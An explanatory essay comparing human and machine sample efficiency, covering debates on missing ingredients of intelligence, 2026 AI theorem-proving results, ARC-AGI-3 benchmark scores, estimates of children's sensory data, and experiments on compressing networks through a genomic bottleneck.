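Lake and colleagues argue that evolution could change the brain's structure, whereas training only adjusts the weights within a structure that researchers have chosen. They suspect that training alone may never produce the ingredients they propose for human-like learning, however much data it uses.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks that people have found few of the ideas so far. He complains that AI researchers often think they need only one more thing, such as memory, continual learning or self-play, in which a program improves by competing against itself. Once a paper demonstrates some version of it, they think the problem is solved. But a program that plays board games against itself uses a very limited form of self-play. Children at play also invent games, change the rules and decide what counts as winning.

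His remaining premise is that AI's current performance is weak evidence that it has the necessary ideas. We can usually assume that a person who talks fluently about an area of mathematics would cope with slightly changed definitions, but we can't safely assume this of a language model, which has learned from vastly more examples of such talk. When a model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, the task may have required less of it than we thought. Benson-Tilsen compares forecasts based on AI's recent progress to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but that required new inventions.

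He doesn't expect models to learn the missing ideas from text, either. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out most of the false starts and hunches that led to them, so a model trained on their papers gets very little information about how mathematicians find proofs.

These premises are mainly about what to assume when nobody knows how intelligence works, as Benson-Tilsen says. Demski objects that similar reasoning would have implied, before anyone had built a bridge, that bridges were a long way off. Steel doesn't form a bridge on its own, but a bridge becomes much more likely when engineers are trying to build one.

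### Originating a concept and copying one

Much of the debate depends on a distinction between originating a concept and copying it. A person can originate a concept that others already have. In Benson-Tilsen's example, small children largely work out for themselves what a chair is, and then attach the word "chair" to that idea. He thinks language models don't learn this way and mostly take their concepts from people.

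If he is right, this could explain part of the gap in sample efficiency, because a model that learns from text alone has to reconstruct each concept from thousands of sentences written by people who already had it.

Demski replies that language models can form some concepts on their own. In an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen answers that the model was only attaching a name to ideas it already had. This answer makes his claim hard to test, because one can describe almost any new concept, human or artificial, as an arrangement of older ones. Demski worries that critics will keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet.

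### Fixing one flaw at a time

In 2025 Demski agreed that language models were poor at novel work and needed far more data than people, but doubted that these weaknesses were fundamental. One reason was that entrants in the BabyLM contest had trained fairly capable models on about as many words as a child encounters.

Someone else at the discussion compared AI research to whack-a-mole, because each time researchers fix one flaw, another appears. This person argued that researchers shouldn't expect to succeed soon without a general theory of intelligence. The comparison came from AI safety, where the first flaw that researchers miss might kill everyone. Demski replied that people trying to make AI more capable can fail as often as they like and try again, so they don't need to understand all the parts in advance.

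Like Byrnes, Demski can accept that intelligence has many parts and still expect developers to reproduce them. This reply works best for flaws that show up in a quick test. If a flaw appears only after years of learning, each new attempt may take years too. Benson-Tilsen expects that evolution has fixed flaws of this kind and that AI developers will miss them. He also thinks benchmarks tend to overlook the most important abilities, because a convenient benchmark has short tasks and clear answers.

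Demski also suggested that even an uncreative AI would greatly speed up research if it could search everything people have written about AI and turn any idea into working code. A professor's complex AI design might take generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If AI could build it in a few weeks, researchers could test all the neglected ideas and learn from the results. Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would much more than double the speed of the research that matters. In his view, most researchers never have an idea of the required kind, and more time wouldn't change that.

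By the end of the debate, Demski had lowered his probability of strongly superhuman AI by 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. Benson-Tilsen's was around 1%.

### New theorems

When Demski asked language models to prove new theorems in 2025, they typically produced a plausible proof with a basic error, such as assuming what they were supposed to prove. The best systems have since become far better at this.

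The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that it can, even when the force on the fluid is smooth. Another model then translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

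On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem by its model Claude. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, in which lengths and angles make sense even with infinitely many dimensions. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of such a space in a regular way. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such rule that can stretch things only by a limited amount must map some smaller part of the space, other than the single point at zero, into itself. Claude constructed one that doesn't. Go Check Yourself reports in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) that the proof passed three separate checking programs and that its formal statement matches the original problem.

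These results refute any general claim that AI fails at novel work. It is harder to say whether the systems originated the main ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the Navier–Stokes strategy to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers of flow into a flow that breaks down. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the simpler Euler equations, but the force they needed wasn't smooth. The AI agents found a way to make it smooth. OpenAI's researchers also helped direct the search. They encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, then used an AI tool to collect the most useful findings and passed them between the groups.

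Claude's proof also built on earlier work. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026), a Vietnamese business news report, says the proof started from an OpenAI draft of 27 September that solved a weaker problem. Claude read the draft on 5 November and had the full proof by 14 November. Earlier in 2026, Claude had improved a well-known result about the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic says Claude did so by combining three pieces of published work.

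Demski had expected something like this, and in the 2025 debate discussed the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what people already know. A system that could work out enough of it would surpass human experts at many tasks, even if it never originated a concept in Benson-Tilsen's sense.

Human mathematicians build on earlier papers too, so building on them doesn't make a proof a copy. But Benson-Tilsen's prediction was more specific. He didn't expect language models, within a few years, to come up with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. The two results don't settle this prediction, because a solution to a famous problem doesn't necessarily contain such a concept, and in the Navier–Stokes case people supplied the unusual strategy. Benson-Tilsen could also reply that the problems needed less general intelligence than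 everyone had thought, but if he gave that reply after every success, no performance could count against him.

The results also don't show how much training data the systems needed. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while they worked, which count as computation rather than outside data. That is 650 times as much language as Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. The zeta-function result took far less work, at two sessions and 31 million tokens according to Anthropic.

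In marginal learning, the systems look much more efficient. The new information that led to Claude's proof was a single draft on a related problem, and a human expert could hardly have started from less. But Claude could use it so well only after general training on far more text than any mathematician reads. Benson-Tilsen predicted that in the next few years, language models probably wouldn't perform as well as 2025 models with 300 times less training data. He later said that he should perhaps have written 1,000 or 3,000 times. Testing this would require training a model on the smaller amount.

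### Writing a part down and training one

Even if human learning depends on many parts that nobody can specify, developers might still be able to reproduce them, as they have with fluent English. Nobody can write out the rules for recognising a friend's face from the side in poor light, yet many phones now recognise their owner's face. Developers chose a network and a training method and supplied many photographs, and the network learned the features that distinguish one face from another.

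This approach needs plenty of examples and a clear way to score each answer. The standard collection of handwritten digits contains 6,000 training images of each digit. Lake and colleagues report that the best networks had an error rate of 0.2%, very close to human performance. But a person can learn an unfamiliar character from a single example. Training reproduced the ability to recognise digits but not the ability to learn new characters quickly, and this camp says quick learning is hard to reproduce.

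In-context learning suggests that training can also produce quick learning. A language model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, though no programmer wrote a procedure for doing so. The ability developed as the model learned to predict the next token. This seriously weakens the argument that a way of learning must be hard to reproduce because it is hard to formalise.

In-context learning doesn't fully answer Benson-Tilsen, because it doesn't last and because developers needed trillions of tokens to produce it. To train a more lasting kind of learning directly, they might have to let a system learn for the equivalent of months or years before they could score it, and each trial would provide only one result. This is also the main drawback of the artificial evolution that Dupoux and colleagues propose.

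The handwriting program needed fewer examples because its designers already knew that people write characters in strokes and built this into the program. The image-recognition network had to learn any such structure from examples, and it did worse even with six times as many as the program had. Developers can often train a part that they can't specify themselves, but in this case training took much more data.

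## Does earlier experience explain the human advantage?

An adult who learns a new video game in two minutes has already spent decades learning about objects, obstacles and doors. Knoche argues that the most striking comparisons between people and machines mostly measure this head start. Researchers have tested two predictions of this view, that people should learn much more slowly when a task makes their knowledge useless and that a machine should learn much faster when given similar knowledge.

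### Hiding what players know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs ladders, fetches a key and opens a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink monster. They told players only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly. They then changed how the game looked or responded, but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. They recruited 120 new players for each version.

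| Change to the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an odd sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6.0 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Pictures mislead (monsters look like coins, for example) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
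| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues are hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had a similar effect.

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. The decoy blocks hurt players' performance more than the plain ones, because players no longer knew which places were worth visiting. The general idea that distinct-looking things are worth investigating helped them more than knowing what keys and ladders are for.

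When every visual cue was hidden, people moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average is probably too low, because the slowest players were the most likely to quit.

This game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so the researchers tested a program on a smaller game. The program received a reward for reaching situations it couldn't predict. It took about 4 million actions to finish the game, and hiding the meaning of objects, their location or the usable surfaces made no significant difference. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers think this is because the program's image-processing network treats similar patterns alike wherever they appear, a prior that its designers gave it.

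People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 after the researchers disguised its objects and surfaces. The disguise cut the human lead over the program from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. There is no such ratio for the fully disguised large game because no program finished it. People were about 11 times slower than usual in that game, but they still knew that things fall and which key moves the character left. Visual knowledge makes people much faster, but the experiment doesn't show that they would lose their whole advantage without it.

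Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards by chance and collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

### Giving a machine similar knowledge

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Their program, EMPA, starts with notions of objects, physics, agents and goals. It assumes that a game contains kinds of objects that move in regular ways, that something definite happens when objects of two kinds touch, and that certain conditions end the game.

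EMPA looks for the set of rules θ that best explains what it has seen. It scores each candidate using Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ)

Here s is the sequence of game states so far and a is the sequence of actions. The last term, p(θ), is the prior, or how plausible the rules seemed before play began. The other term on the right measures how well those rules predict what happened. To learn more about the rules, EMPA plans ways to cause collisions it hasn't observed yet, such as pushing a box into a hole. It then uses its best set of rules to simulate the results of different moves and picks a promising sequence.

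The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. They measured efficiency by multiplying the share of levels a player completed by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79 of the 90. People were more than 100 times as efficient as an improved version of DQN, the Atari program described earlier, on 67 games and more than 10,000 times as efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes to clear a path, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. The improved DQN took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and never finished the third.

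This is strong evidence that the right prior can cut the experience needed in practice by a factor of a thousand or more. But EMPA's prior suited these games unusually well. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to learn to see. It also searched for rules in a subset of the language in which programmers had written the games. With ten kinds of object, that language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games, but about 125 well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick out one of them. A player who also has to discover that objects exist faces a much larger search.

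A commenter on Knoche's essay took the result to mean that much of human efficiency comes from priors, and that ordinary learning methods can match people once they have those priors. Another replied that EMPA isn't a deep-learning system, so its results are weak evidence about the gap between people and deep learning. EMPA also uses planned exploration in addition to its prior. When the researchers replaced that exploration with random moves, EMPA failed badly on games that required a long sequence of steps before anything informative happened.

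### Games that nobody has played

Neither experiment shows whether a machine can acquire such a prior by itself and use it on something new. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 unfamiliar games released in March 2026, is a better test. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The designers use only a few basic ideas: objects persist and collide, shapes have insides and outsides, things fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They exclude letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go", so they would not allow the keys and ladders in the game that Dubey's team built.

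The score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical successful person took and a is the number the machine took. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A machine can earn a little extra by beating the human figure, and later levels count for more. The amount of computation between actions doesn't affect the score, so the benchmark measures efficiency in interactions rather than in computation.

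The human figures come from 458 members of the public, who played in a San Francisco test centre and saw each game only once. ARC Prize says people can solve every game, meaning that at least two people solved each one. But in the 25 public games listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed the game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). In one game, only two of the 14 people who tried it succeeded.

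When the benchmark came out, the best general-purpose model scored 0.5%. These models had trained on trillions of tokens, so a large amount of experience wasn't enough by itself. Scores have since risen very quickly.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
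| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The autumn scores come from ARC Prize's results page and, for the standard set-up, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. OpenAI produced the 38.3% figure itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official test had discarded the model's reasoning after each action. A person who forgot every thought between moves would also look like a slow learner. By September, the standard set-up let a model carry forward notes it chose to keep, but a large gap remained. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting when its earlier reasoning was preserved.

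ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact shorthand and used them to plan. Tsividis and colleagues had built this way of learning into EMPA by hand, whereas GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand. This supports Knoche's view that a system with rich enough knowledge can learn new things from very little, and counts against the idea that programmers must supply the relevant concepts.

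Developers may also have prepared their models for this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. If developers did use thousands of practice games, that slow training on the genre partly explains how quickly the models learned each new game. People who play a lot of video games have had some of that preparation too.

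### How much data does a child take in?

Most of what a child experiences before school isn't language. Yann LeCun, one of the researchers behind the three-system design described earlier, has used this to argue that children learn from more data than language models do. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye is connected to the brain by about a million nerve fibres, and in 2024 LeCun assumed that each fibre carried 10 bytes a second:

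16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A text corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, comes to 2 × 10¹³ bytes. On these figures, the child has received more than 50 times as much data.

Ten bytes a second per fibre is too high. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or about 10 bits (1.25 bytes) per fibre. At that rate, the child's total falls to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about seven times the text corpus. Text corpora have also grown. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens come to 6.6 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes per token, so a four-year-old has received only about twice as much data as the model. An 18-year-old, after about 105,000 waking hours, has received about 14 times as much as the model.

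These figures measure what the nerves carry, much of which is repetitive. A child who looks at a bedroom wall for a minute receives 150 million bytes but learns almost nothing from them. Nobody knows how many tokens a second of ordinary life is worth to a brain, so estimates of the useful amount vary enormously. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Knoche thinks that even a 12-year-old's experience could match or exceed the training data of a frontier model. Reaching 100 billion tokens by age 18 would take about 260 a second, while matching DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 87,000 a second.

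### Learning without sight or hearing

Byrnes thinks the size of this stream matters much less than LeCun's argument suggests. He recalls roughly that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, yet people blind from birth are just as intelligent as anyone else. If the 99% figure is right, a blind 18-year-old has received less than 10¹³ bytes through the other senses, or about a seventh of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's text.

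This is a serious problem for any explanation based on the volume of data, but a smaller one for the view that experience matters. A blind child who handles a cup, drops it, hears it break and is told off learns about objects, causes and other people. Hearing and touch may teach the child nearly everything that sight would have taught about how the world works, in far fewer bytes.

Byrnes and Patel extend the argument to people who are deaf and blind, or only deaf, but neither cites a study. The best-known example is Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later earned a university degree. But she could see and hear until then, and a teacher later spent years spelling words into her hand. People who are deafblind from birth are rare, and many have other disabilities, so it is hard to isolate the effect of lacking both senses.

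Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still develop full general intelligence. But sign languages are full languages, and fluent signers exchange ideas about as fast as speakers do. Deaf children who aren't exposed to a language they can perceive in their first years often have lasting difficulty with grammar. So some kinds of early experience seem hard to replace, even though the total amount can vary widely.

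### Giving machines and young animals the same input

A more direct test is to train a machine on what a particular child saw and heard. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues did this with recordings from a camera that one Australian child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video with speech covered about 1% of the child's waking life. A network with no built-in knowledge of objects or grammar learned to match video frames to the words spoken at the time.

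The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four pictures. It chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, got 67%, so the extra data made little difference on this test. But matching a word to a picture is a small part of what a two-year-old can do with language. The network never had to produce a sentence, follow an instruction or work out what someone wanted.

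Researchers can control everything a newborn animal has seen. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University raises chicks in chambers where the only object is a virtual one on a screen. After a few days, the chicks can recognise it from angles they have never seen. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, recorded what a chick moving through it would see, and trained a network on those images. The network learned without labels, by treating images that came close together in time as views of the same thing. It could do the same recognition tasks as the chicks.

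Neither learner had any earlier visual experience, so this comparison avoids the main objection to comparing teenagers with untrained networks. The network needed no more data than the chick on this task. However, the network only had to process images, while the chick also had to walk, find food and decide that the object was worth following, all within its first days. The chick hatched with some of these abilities, and how much evolution can supply in this way is a separate question.

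### Learning to drive

Counting earlier experience can greatly narrow the gap between human and machine learning but still leave much of it unexplained, as learning to drive shows. A teenager needs about 20 to 30 hours of practice. Adding the roughly 93,000 waking hours from the previous 16 years multiplies the teenager's total data by several thousand. Patel says Waymo and Tesla have still needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times that total to train their cars. The lower figure would mean about 93 million hours of driving, or nearly 3 billion miles at 30 miles an hour.

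Companies also want their cars to drive much more safely than a teenager, and may need a lot of that data for rare dangers that a new driver would handle badly. So some of the remaining gap comes from holding the cars to a higher standard.

Byrnes doubts that any known algorithm could make such good use of years of earlier experience. If one could, Byrnes thinks, someone would already have used it for self-driving cars, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. Knoche disagrees, partly because a car has to carry its own computer, and Knoche's proposed driving program would need more than a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's current onboard hardware has.

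That limit explains why no company sells such a car, but not why nobody has shown the method working in a laboratory, where a data centre could run the program and a simulator could replace the road. Cost may partly explain this, but Knoche also accepts that some necessary ideas are missing, especially for training a world model that can keep learning in new places.

By Knoche's own estimate, the program would get about two years of varied real driving. Even if it drove day and night, that would be 17,500 hours, less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life but about 600 times the teenager's driving practice. If the program worked, it would be more efficient than the teenager in total data but much less efficient in marginal learning, so the comparison depends heavily on what counts as data.

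### One more skill

Patel thinks earlier experience doesn't explain the human advantage in marginal learning. Pretraining has already given a model broad experience, yet developers still pay hundreds of experts to teach it each new skill. Patel points to job advertisements for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers who write realistic securities filings. Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for these experts, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before it can learn from its successes.

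The advertisements are good evidence of what developers buy but weaker evidence of what a model needs, because a company that sells a model to millions of people wants it to format almost any document correctly at the first attempt. Nobody has published a comparison in which a trained model and an educated adult learn the same new office skill to the same standard.

Educated people also vary more than Patel's example of the programmer suggests. Nam and McClelland, in *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, taught a single Sudoku technique to 271 adults with little or no experience of the puzzle. They worked through a tutorial and then 25 practice puzzles, with an explanation after every mistake. Only 88, about a third, learned to solve the puzzles consistently. Those who succeeded usually did so within about ten puzzles, and could then solve puzzles with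 rows, columns and digits they hadn't practised on.

Participants with more education, particularly in high-school mathematics, were more likely to succeed. Nam and McClelland suggest that school gradually teaches people how to learn from instructions and explanations. The correlation could also arise because people who were already good at such puzzles took more mathematics. But a neural network designed for Sudoku, trained without instructions on the same narrow range of examples, learned far more slowly than the successful participants. It also failed completely when the puzzles varied in a way its designers hadn't planned for.

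Knoche answers Patel by pointing to in-context learning. The ARC-AGI-3 results are a demanding example, since the models worked out each game while playing it. They matched human efficiency, measured by the number of actions, on games that many people failed to finish. So Patel's claim that trained models need far more examples than people for each new skill is false for at least some skills, if the learner is allowed to forget them afterwards.

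Robots are a harder case. Patel says a person can learn to operate almost any robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model got five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before facing rooms it hadn't seen. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts, including every attempt to play a toy piano.

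None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes. All nine could steer the robot around a warehouse, but they had trouble gripping objects. Better control software may help. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, GPT-6.2 Astra stood up three bottles in five of ten attempts, then succeeded every time after researchers gave it tools for adjusting the arms' speed and sending several commands at once. But the pattern of failures also fits Knoche's account. Models are trained on plenty of text about rooms and pianos, but little about how to grip a wet plate, because people learn that by handling plates and seldom write it down.

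## How much could evolution have built in?

A newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure. One common explanation for why humans learn more efficiently than neural networks is that evolution served as our pretraining. Natural selection shaped the brain over many generations, and every baby inherits the result. On this view, it is unfair to compare a baby with a network that starts from random weights.

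In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Training a network has to do the work of both evolution and a lifetime of learning, so Zador thinks "supervised evolution" would describe it about as well as "supervised learning". *The data black hole at the center of AI* rejects the comparison with evolution because the genome is too small to hold anything like a model's weights.

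### What fits in a genome

One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

Storing one bit for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, 16,000 times the human genome's capacity, and still wouldn't record which neurons each synapse connects. Zador calculates that specifying one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits for each synapse, which brings the total to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. The human genome therefore can't list the brain's connections. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a complete table of its possible connections needs about 90,000 bits, far fewer than the 200 million or so its genome can hold.

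*The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the size of the human genome as 3 GB, which counts each base pair as a full byte. A base pair needs only two bits, so the correct figure is about 0.75 GB. This strengthens the essay's argument, because it leaves even less room for evolution to have built anything in.

Much of the genome may also do nothing useful. In *How Much Information is in DNA?*, Dynomight starts with the roughly 12 billion bits in both parental copies and guesses that a person could do without 75% to 98% of them. The article puts the remainder at 60 to 750 megabytes, but it counts the two bits per base pair twice. The corrected range is about 30 to 375 megabytes, which covers the whole body as well as the brain.

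How far the genome falls short depends on how much the brain stores. Byrnes's low estimate for everything a brain has learned is 12.5 gigabytes, only 16 times the genome's capacity. But a literal version of the pretraining claim fails on any of these figures. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes, about 2,000 times the genome's capacity.

### What a small genome leaves open

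The calculation measures storage, but a prior can save a lot of data while taking up little space. A few kilobytes of well-chosen assumptions could in principle replace a huge amount of experience. For example, a programmer needs only one line of code to make an image-recognition network treat every part of a picture alike. According to *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023), the early network LeNet-5 has 61,706 adjustable numbers with this rule and more than 400,000 without it. With the rule, the network also doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner of the picture.

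A small genome doesn't prove that the brain's learning algorithm is simple, either. Byrnes thinks the genome couldn't hold a very complicated design, but that depends on what counts as complicated. Knoche's few hundred lines of training code would take perhaps 20 kilobytes. If only 10 megabytes of the genome concerned the brain, and each specialised mechanism needed 2 kilobytes, there would be room for 5,000 mechanisms. These numbers are only illustrative, but the many-parts view doesn't require anything close to the whole genome.

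The number of genes doesn't set a clear limit either. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts the number of protein-coding genes at roughly 20,000, but cells use genes in combination, and the same gene can do different jobs in different places.

Development can turn a short description into a very large structure. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size. But if a particular circuit takes 100 bits to specify, those bits have to come from the genome or from something reliably present in the environment, such as light falling on the eyes.

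Researchers have several ideas about what the genome does specify. Zador emphasises wiring rules, which determine which kinds of neurons connect and how strongly. *The data black hole at the center of AI* suggests that evolution found good hyperparameters, such as how quickly connections change, and good loss functions, the measures of error that learning tries to reduce. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the genome to source code that trains a program to play *Pac-Man*. A person's lifetime of learning is like running that code, and an adult's way of thinking is like the trained player.

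The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that evolution may have created many loss functions, which switch on in different brain areas at different ages. A child would then be born with something like a school curriculum. The genome could also specify what a child finds rewarding.

These proposals would require very different amounts of engineering. Developers already use automatic searches to choose a handful of settings, but a long curriculum with separate targets for each brain area would be much harder to guess. Byrnes expects engineers to manage without repeating evolution, as they did when they built aircraft. That is plausible for the general learner, but less so for a curriculum that evolution built up over millions of years of trial and error.

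### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the genomic bottleneck. He thinks it may be useful because the genome can hold only general rules, so evolution can't build in details that stop being true when circumstances change.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this with pairs of artificial networks. The larger network did a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The smaller one served as its genome, taking labels for any two neurons in the large network and producing the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to imitate the resulting weights, and used its output as the large network's starting weights in the next generation. They repeated this 500 times for the digit task.

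The digit network had 636,010 parameters and its genome had 1,973, a 322-fold compression. A network grown from this genome recognised 94% of new digits before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was 79%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a network grown from a genome 92 times smaller than itself scored 76% before any training of its own, compared with 89% after full training.

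This shows that a short description can produce a network that works immediately. But the networks didn't learn any faster. On CIFAR-10 they started at a higher level and then improved along the same curve as a network that had reached that level from random weights. A head start is separate from fast learning, and an account of human sample efficiency has to explain both.

The inherited structure sometimes helped with a new task. Shuvaev and colleagues used the photograph genome to start a network that had to read house numbers. It learned as quickly as one that started with all the photograph network's weights, although the genome was 92 times smaller than those weights. But a genome for digits slightly slowed learning about pictures of clothes. In another test, networks had to make a simulated cheetah run forward. Ordinary networks often made it move in odd ways, such as sliding on its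 back, while compressed networks made it run normally and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger.

As one would expect from the pretraining comparison, the experiments didn't reduce the total amount of data, because the genome had to learn from the same images over many generations. The experiments also let the results of lifetime learning pass directly into the genome, which natural inheritance doesn't do.

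Barabási and colleagues used wiring rules closer to biology. Each neuron expresses certain genes, and the strength of a connection depends on which genes the two neurons express:

W = X O Xᵀ

X lists each neuron's genes, O gives the strength of attraction or repulsion between each pair of genes, and W contains the resulting connections. In one version, a neuron's genes depend only on its position, much as chemical gradients guide cells in an embryo. The number of parameters then doesn't grow with the number of neurons. Roughly 155 numbers specified all of the about 622,000 weights in one network, a 4,000-fold compression, and the network recognised more than 80% of digits.

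Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the method to memory. Their network reads a stream of ones and zeros and has to report, for example, whether the last several digits contained an odd number of ones. It consists of copies of one module, and a small generator network produces the connections between them. Training the connections directly takes more parameters for each extra digit the network has to remember, while the generator stays nearly the same size. Hamidi and colleagues call the result more efficient learning, but they measure efficiency as task difficulty divided by the number of trained parameters, not by the number of examples.

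All three groups adjusted their genomes with the standard training method for neural networks, which evolution doesn't have. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes an experiment by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that used an evolutionary search instead. They evolved only the probabilities that different types of neuron would connect. Without any learning, the resulting networks could do some basic computations and control movement.

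### Skills and expectations at birth

Animals show how much a genome can specify. A colt walks within hours of birth, spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch, and young turtles head for the sea. Some species of deer mice dig long, complicated burrows and others dig simple ones. Zador describes experiments in which pups grew up with foster mothers of another species and still dug the burrows typical of their own species.

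These skills are elaborate, but most of them aren't learned quickly so much as inherited. A colt can walk on its first day because the ability is largely inborn, not because it learned from very few examples. People are born unable to do much and spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. They depend more on inherited structure that makes later learning easier.

Rats have structure of this kind. Some cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, become active only when the rat is in a particular place. They begin to do this when a pup first explores outside the nest. The rat inherits the ability to map its surroundings and learns each map from experience.

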